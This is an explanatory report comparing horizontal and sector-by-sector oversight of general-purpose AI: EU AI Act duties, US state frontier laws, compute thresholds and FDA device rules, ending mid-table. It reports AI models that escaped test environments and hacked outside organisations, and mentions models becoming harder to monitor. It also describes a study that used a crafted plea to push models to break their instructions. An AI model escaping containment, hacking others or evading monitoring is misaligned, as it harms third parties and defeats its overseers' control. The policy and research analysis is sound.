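# Horizontal versus sector-by-sector oversight of general-purpose AI systems

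## What is the choice between horizontal and sector-by-sector oversight?

General-purpose AI models can perform many tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known example. Governments can oversee general-purpose AI in two broad ways. Under horizontal oversight, rules and supervision apply to AI itself, in every field where people use it. Under sectoral oversight, the authorities that already supervise a single field, such as medical devices, banking or machinery, apply that field's own law to any AI used in it.

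Horizontal and sector-by-sector oversight differ in what the rules cover, regardless of who writes them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Rules for AI in general would count as horizontal even if a banking supervisor issued them.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

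Patients and borrowers deal with an AI system, a usable product or service built around one or more models, and never with a model on its own. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found that the boundary between models and systems was often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A chatbot, for instance, usually adds standing instructions, filters and a text box.

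The boundary between a model and an application built on it can decide who is to blame. In a Chinese dispute that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the application had drawn the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. These changed the service but did not affect any personal data the model had already absorbed.

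The EU's AI Act of 2024, the main example of a horizontal law, gives the companies involved legal names, which are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses a system under its own authority; somebody who uses one privately is not a deployer. When one company builds a system around another's model, the first is the provider of the system and the second is the provider of the model, and each has its own duties. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions, not including the US and China, and found that only the EU separates models from systems in binding law. In the others, it is often unclear whether a rule applies to the company that trains a model, to those who put a finished system into use, or to everyone involved.

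### One model, three products

To illustrate the division of work, suppose a supplier develops a general-purpose model. A medical software company uses the model to build a triage assistant that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and sells the assistant to hospitals. A bank uses the model to build a tool that reads applications for its loan desk and recommends which to accept. The supplier also offers its own chatbot to the public. The supplier updates the model several times a year, and each update changes all three products unless their makers can stay on an older version.

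| | Provider | Deployer | Who could oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | Medical software company | Hospital | Medical device regulator |
| Loan desk tool | Bank | Bank | Financial supervisor |
| Consumer chatbot | Supplier | None, when people use it privately | Consumer or data protection authority; in the EU also the AI Office |
| The model itself | Supplier | None | An AI authority, where one exists; in the EU, the AI Office |

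The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also gives the Office sole power to enforce the Act against systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as the chatbot. The triage assistant and the loan tool stay with national authorities because other companies built them, and the regulation in any case makes exceptions for medical devices and for the financial institutions that financial supervisors oversee. In a country that relies on sector regulators alone, the triage assistant and the loan tool would have much the same overseers, but no regulator would be responsible for the model itself.

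### What a rule can attach to

A lawmaker who wants to reach any of this has to choose what the rule attaches to, and there are four candidates.

- The model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on the most capable models, and presumes that a model belongs among them once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- The system. In July 2026 the EU adopted a ban on marketing AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems intended for that purpose, and also systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Developing the technical capability remains lawful.
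- The use. A Brazilian resolution on AI in the judiciary, which Schwab and colleagues record, requires reports of adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. It binds the courts that use the technology.
- The developing company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules for any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, whatever its models look like. They point out that US law already treats many banks and insurers in this way, while it regulates medicines product by product.

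Of these four, rules on models and on developers are nearly always horizontal, since a model does not belong to any one field. Rules on use can be either horizontal or sectoral. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk management plans wherever an AI system had a material effect on people's access to banking, insurance, healthcare, education or jobs. It would have regulated use, but it was a horizontal rule because it covered all those fields.

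The test for who a rule covers does not have to match the duty the rule imposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists possible tests that include the developer's number of employees, the cost of computing, a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) and its number of commercial users. A statute could cover companies based on the size of their models, for example, but regulate how they vet their staff or guard their secrets.

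### How product regulation usually works

Regulators of devices and machines mostly follow a cycle, which the EU AI Act has adopted for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The maker first declares an intended use. The Act's definition of this covers what the maker says in the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, as well as claims by sales staff. The maker must then show, before sale, that the product meets the requirements, in a check that EU law calls a conformity assessment. Makers may do this check themselves for some products, but for others an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to take part.

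After the sale, the maker has to keep collecting information about the product's use and correct what goes wrong. The product must be assessed again if it undergoes what the Act calls a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the maker announced in advance can therefore avoid a new assessment. Medical regulators have also moved towards allowing such changes, after first requiring that algorithms be locked so that they could not change in use.

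All this works best for a product that has one purpose and stays the same between checks. The supplier in the example declares no particular purpose for its model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that one model can assess loan applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and that each use raises different concerns. The check before sale therefore has no specific use to test. The developer of a single-purpose tool can set aside cases with known answers and count how many the tool gets right. Evaluators of a general-purpose model rely on benchmarks, which often bear little resemblance to the work people give the model, and the results can change with the wording of the instructions. A developer can document known biases in its training data but, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026)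 notes, it probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London.

Monitoring is also fragmented. A hospital sees triage errors and a bank sees bad loans from the same model, but only the supplier can retrain it. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in the twenty jurisdictions they studied that requires any body to combine reports of these problems, so no one is responsible for spotting a fault that shows up only across several products.

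Updates are probably the hardest part. When the supplier changes the model, the triage assistant can change without any decision by the company that sells it, and that company may then have to check it again for its regulator several times a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banks. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the firm does next, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A model that its supplier keeps revising is more like the bank's product.

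The triage assistant does have a declared use, so a regulator can test it on triage cases much as it would test any other device. But the cycle works badly for the underlying model and its updates.

### From two approaches to mixtures

An early comparison of the EU and China, published in 2023 by the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, while the AI Act was still a draft, contrasted horizontal regulation with "vertical" regulation, meaning separate rules for separate applications or types of AI. The EU leaned horizontal, with a single law that sorted nearly all uses of AI into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses subject only to voluntary measures. China leaned vertical, with requirements specific to each application. Its first such regulation covered recommendation algorithms and, among other things, required companies to avoid price discrimination and overly demanding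 workloads for delivery drivers. The next covered generated content such as deepfakes and required consent from people whose face or voice a provider altered.

Even then, neither the EU nor China took a purely horizontal or purely sector-by-sector approach. The EU's draft left the precise requirements to technical standards bodies, national regulators and courts, while both Chinese regulations required developers to enter their algorithms in a common registry. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that neither approach was fully sufficient on its own. One general law cannot set meaningfully specific requirements for every application, and many unconnected rules are expensive for companies and regulators.

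The comparison needs some care as evidence about sector regulators, because "vertical" here does not quite mean "sectoral". China's regulations targeted kinds of technology, so a rule about generated video applies to banks and film studios alike. Such a rule would probably count as horizontal under the definition that Schwab and colleagues use.

China and the EU have both adjusted their approaches since. China still has no comprehensive AI law and keeps adding targeted rules, including measures for AI services that imitate human interaction, in force since 15 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*). But it has also added a general article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026 (Caixin Global, 2025), and its cabinet put faster work on a comprehensive law on the 2026 agenda (MLex,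 *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*). The EU has taken a step toward sector-by-sector oversight with a July 2026 regulation, under which most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and machinery law covers it instead.

Mixtures are also common elsewhere. South Korea has a horizontal AI statute with binding duties, but its only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Taiwan has two binding sectoral statutes and a non-binding general risk framework. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues have at least one sectoral instrument aimed at general-purpose AI. That figure probably understates the mixing, because the survey leaves out ordinary sectoral laws, such as those on medical devices and banking, which apply to AI products even when they don't mention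 AI.

Most governments therefore have to decide how to divide the work. In the example, somebody has to examine the model, somebody has to examine the triage assistant, and the two need a way to handle model updates that change the assistant.

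## What do horizontal rules require of a general-purpose model?

The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of horizontal rules for general-purpose models, in a separate chapter. In the example of the triage assistant and the loan desk tool, that chapter's duties fall on the supplier of the model, which must document the model and inform the companies that build on it. Suppliers of the most capable models must also look for dangers to society at large and reduce them. The chapter does not require the supplier to show that the model sorts emergency patients correctly.

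### Which models count

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is close to the everyday one, but requires the model to have "significant generality" and to perform its many tasks competently. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, even if its training exceeded that figure, because it does one narrow job.

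The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The first enforcement dispute, described below, centres on this exception.

### Duties on every provider

Since 2 August 2025, the provider of any general-purpose model has had to:

- keep technical documentation on the model and its training, which the AI Office can demand;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
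- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

The second duty matters most to the maker of the triage assistant, because it has to satisfy a medical regulator and did not train the model itself. The minimum list in the Act's annex is fairly thin. It includes the model's architecture, permitted uses, input formats and training data, but no test results. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), go further for high-risk systems. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the system's provider will get, so that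 the provider can meet its own obligations. But the same amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Extra duties above 10^25 operations

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has such capabilities.

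Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a standard language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. Doubling the parameters would raise the total to 1.8 × 10^25. The total also includes fine-tuning and the compute used to produce synthetic training data, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

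The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be well before training ends. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, which requires a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

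The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into procedures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

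A company that signs the safety and security chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will handle systemic risk. Every assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines tiers in advance, usually by what the model can do, and states which tiers it would accept. It then tests the model, normally using both its own staff and independent outside evaluators. If the risk is unacceptable even with safeguards, the company has promised not to go ahead.

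The results go into a model report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sets its own tiers, so the AI Office mostly examines whether the company's reasoning is sound.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code's security measures include sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments that a model should not be able to leave.

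Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

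### When the model changes

Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the supplier does to a model after the initial large training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. An update therefore does not normally create a new model with new duties, but the supplier must keep the model's documentation current.

The Code is more demanding. A signatory must update the model report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has made the model more capable, the company has given it new tools or more computing power to use when answering, or a serious incident has exposed a flaw. If the company is making the change deliberately, the updated report must be ready when the change goes live. A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing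 relevant has changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

No authority approves an update beforehand. The supplier judges whether a change is big enough to report, and the test covers only systemic risk. An update that made the model worse at recognising the signs of a stroke would not require a new report, because it would not affect the supplier's case on cyberattacks and weapons. The Act requires the supplier to keep its information for the triage company up to date, but it sets no notice period before an update.

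The guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the supplier trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the triage company would become a model provider only if it used more than 10^25 on its own training. Fine-tuning on hospital records might take about 10^21, one ten-thousandth of that. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other.

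The Commission described the one-third figure as indicative and expected few modifications to reach it. The threshold keeps hospitals' suppliers and other small firms out of a regime designed for large laboratories. But a modification that uses little compute can still do damage, for instance by undoing the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The modifier would almost certainly fall below the threshold, and the original provider would not have made the change.

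### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

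The European Commission has broad powers to evaluate models. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, it can require access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, which allows for models that providers keep updating.

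So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

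The more serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission followed up with questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

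*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that by 25 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each answered two requests, and the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

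The Act may not apply at all, because both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police tests as such, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. 黃 reports both views. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, attributes the problem to the Act's drafting, because the duties are written for models that have been placed on the market and a laboratory may never intend to release the model that escapes.

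The Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence that the companies assessed risks badly, which, according to Bloomberg's sources, might count as a failure even during internal research. This approach looks easier to defend when the companies already sell systemic-risk models and have signed a code with rules on containing them, but it would still stretch a duty about one model to cover another that is not yet on sale. If the exemption holds, ordinary laws against hacking would still apply, but models in testing will largely escape product regulation in the EU, because a medical or financial regulator has no product to examine at that stage either.

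Staffing is another limit. Before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendments have since given the Office many AI systems to supervise as well. It gets some outside help from companies that build on a model, which can now complain to the Office if they think the model's provider has neglected its documentation, copyright or security duties, and from employees, who have a confidential channel (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

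### Why the missing standards matter

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard and, if the result is satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The company knows what to do, and an authority that thinks it has not complied has to explain why following the standard was not enough.

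The standards bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline for standards on the AI Act's high-risk requirements, then missed a second deadline in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council added a duty to request standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, but that duty covers only the requirements for high-risk systems.

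Until a standard exists, providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. The Commission could still find that a signatory that followed every measure had failed to comply with the Act, though it must take commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. This looser arrangement may suit general-purpose models for now, because testing methods change quickly and a standard that fixed today's methods could protect companies long after those methods had stopped working.

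### California and New York

In the US, the closest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws face a federal campaign against state regulation of AI.

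| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Company size | Any | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
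| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require developers to reduce risk to any particular level, though the EU's duty to mitigate arguably does. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that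 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it.

California's rules go further than the EU's in one respect. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and regularly send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the rules can cover a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. But the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model hacked another company without hurting anyone, the incident would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

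California counts the compute from later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the 10^26-operation threshold. But a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training reaches that scale. Neither the triage company nor the bank would have duties under SB 53.

### Is training compute a good stand-in for risk?

All three laws use training compute to decide who has the heaviest duties. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for this to work well. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every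 eight months. If that rate had continued, matching a model that needed 10^25 operations when the EU published the Act in July 2024 would take only about 8 × 10^23 by December 2026, roughly a twelfth as much and far below the Act's threshold.

Developers can also make a small model more capable without adding much to its own training compute, either by training it on the outputs of a larger model or by letting it compute for longer each time it answers a question. Meanwhile, more and more models above the threshold are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted over 30 models above 10^25 floating-point operations by mid-2025.

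In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. A company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a threshold based on it spares small developers, since only rich companies can afford enough compute to reach it. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base decisions about safeguards on evaluations of the models themselves.

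The EU's rules broadly follow this advice, since crossing the threshold triggers an evaluation and the provider can contest the presumption. Compute therefore seems defensible as a filter for the largest new models. It works much less well for small models that have become dangerous, because the Commission must learn of them in some other way before it can designate them. The revenue test in California and New York does not help, because it exempts small companies from the main duties even when their models exceed the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate firms based on their research spending would deal better with efficient models from large laboratories, but it would also miss small firms.

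Regulators also depend on companies to report their compute honestly. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute use and evaluation results. The thresholds are easier to update. The Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new law, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

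## When does a sector regulator have power over a general-purpose model?

A sector regulator usually gains power when somebody offers a product for a purpose in its field. That power covers the product and the company selling it, but seldom the company that supplied the model inside. US medical device law sets this out in the most detail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in an August 2026 discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised.

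### Intended use

US law defines a medical device, roughly, as an instrument that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and does not work mainly by chemical action. Software can qualify, and the difficult cases usually depend on what "intended" means. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from labels, advertisements, statements by the company's staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A company therefore can't avoid regulation just by leaving medical uses off the label.

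A company's knowledge of how people use its product can also be evidence that it intends that use, even if it never advertised it. However, when the FDA has authorised a device for one purpose and doctors use it for another, the maker's knowledge of this is not enough on its own to show that it intended the new use. This exception applies only to authorised devices, and the supplier of a general chatbot has no authorisation. The FDA could therefore argue that a supplier who knows that many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms intends the chatbot for that use. It is unclear whether a court would agree when the same chatbot also writes essays and computer code.

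### The exemption for decision support

Congress removed some software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or prevention. The software must meet all four statutory criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

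1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

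The first criterion depends on the form of the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers. The FDA also reads it as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive, because the law refers to supporting a professional's judgement.

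For the fourth, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how the software performed in clinical studies. The FDA does not accept software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, and people under time pressure tend to rely too much on automated suggestions.

This last criterion may be hard to meet for a product built on somebody else's model. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool still counts as a device because its maker does not explain which parts of the patient's record it uses, whether the test data were independent of the development data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A company that licenses a general-purpose model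 may know even less about the training data. The company could have the model cite a clinical guideline for each recommendation, but the reasons a language model gives do not always reflect how it reached its answer.

A product can also be partly exempt. If the triage assistant also drafted discharge summaries, the FDA could treat the triage function as a device and the drafting function as exempt. After a public consultation, the health secretary can bring an exempt type of software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

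### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products on 6 January 2026, then reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, decision support generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this was awkward when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements in such cases if the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

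This is enforcement discretion, which is weaker than an exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that single-answer software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA keeps its power over these products and can use it again. The agency has not explained how a developer should tell whether only one option is "clinically appropriate".

FDA oversight still depends heavily on urgency. The FDA will not enforce the rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from smoking history, blood pressure and similar information. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. Likewise, software can sort patients with chronic low back pain into those who need a surgeon and those who don't, but software that sorts patients with acute back pain after an accident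 is a device.

The second document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version. The FDA had warned the company WHOOP that its wearable blood pressure product was a device, because measuring blood pressure was inherently linked to diagnosing disease. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive product can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without counting as a device if its maker intends it only for wellness and it does not guide medical treatment. The product may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse users.

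Wellness software without sensors has similar freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease falls outside the definition of a device. If the software links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. A chatbot that plans someone's exercise could fall under either rule, but one that interprets chest pain is closer to diagnosing.

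Neither change settles the regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots. Covington notes that the decision support guidance does not address health chatbots or symptom checkers, or explain how products using generative AI could meet the four criteria. Drafts of the guidance before 2022 would have left some consumer tools unregulated, but the FDA dropped that proposal and did not revive it in 2026.

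### Same answer, different law

Suppose a patient has chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The triage assistant tells a nurse that this may be a heart attack and the patient needs emergency care immediately. At home, the patient could get the same answer from the supplier's chatbot.

The triage assistant is a device because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision, even if it reads only typed notes and single test results and so passes the first two criteria. The FDA's examples of devices include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre, and software that identifies possible heart attacks from written heart-test reports and blood results. Enforcement discretion does not cover the assistant, because it still requires software to meet the fourth criterion, which the assistant does not meet.

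The chatbot's position depends on what its supplier intends, and two other products could give the same answer with different legal results.

| Product | Intended use | Is it a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | Helps emergency staff sort patients by urgency | Yes |
| Chest pain app | Tells patients whether to seek care | Yes, though the FDA does not enforce the rules for some symptom checkers |
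| Reference tool for doctors | Matches symptoms to guidelines in non-urgent appointments | No, if it meets all four criteria |
| Consumer chatbot | None declared in medicine | Not in practice, unless the FDA can show medical intent |

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) write in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that most large language models carry disclaimers saying they are not intended for medical advice, so the FDA does not regulate them. Martin and Peile (2026), however, argue in *AI in Medicine* that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, as a device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care. A dedicated health service looks like better evidence of medical intent than a chatbot that happens to answer medical questions.

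The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which Innolitics describes in detail, would rank software by how strongly it directs or takes action and how bad the consequences would be if it were wrong. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, although it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Advice to patients may rank higher than advice to clinicians because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also consider whole conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions on what to do.

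But this ranking applies only to devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify which generative AI functions are devices. A chatbot could therefore give advice that the FDA considers high-risk and still not need the agency's authorisation.

### Can instructions keep a model within the exemption?

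A company might try to stay within the exemption by instructing a general-purpose model not to give directives. Weissman and colleagues tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

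Each model then received three requests. The first was for advice on preventive care. The second described one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do, which the researchers had designed to get the model to break its instructions. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. They then repeated the procedure with longer instructions containing 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance.

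Neither model's final answers on preventive care were device-like, although Llama-3 sometimes began such an answer and then replaced it with a refusal. The emergencies produced very different results:

| Share of responses that were device-like | Short instructions | With 48 FDA examples |
|---|---|---|
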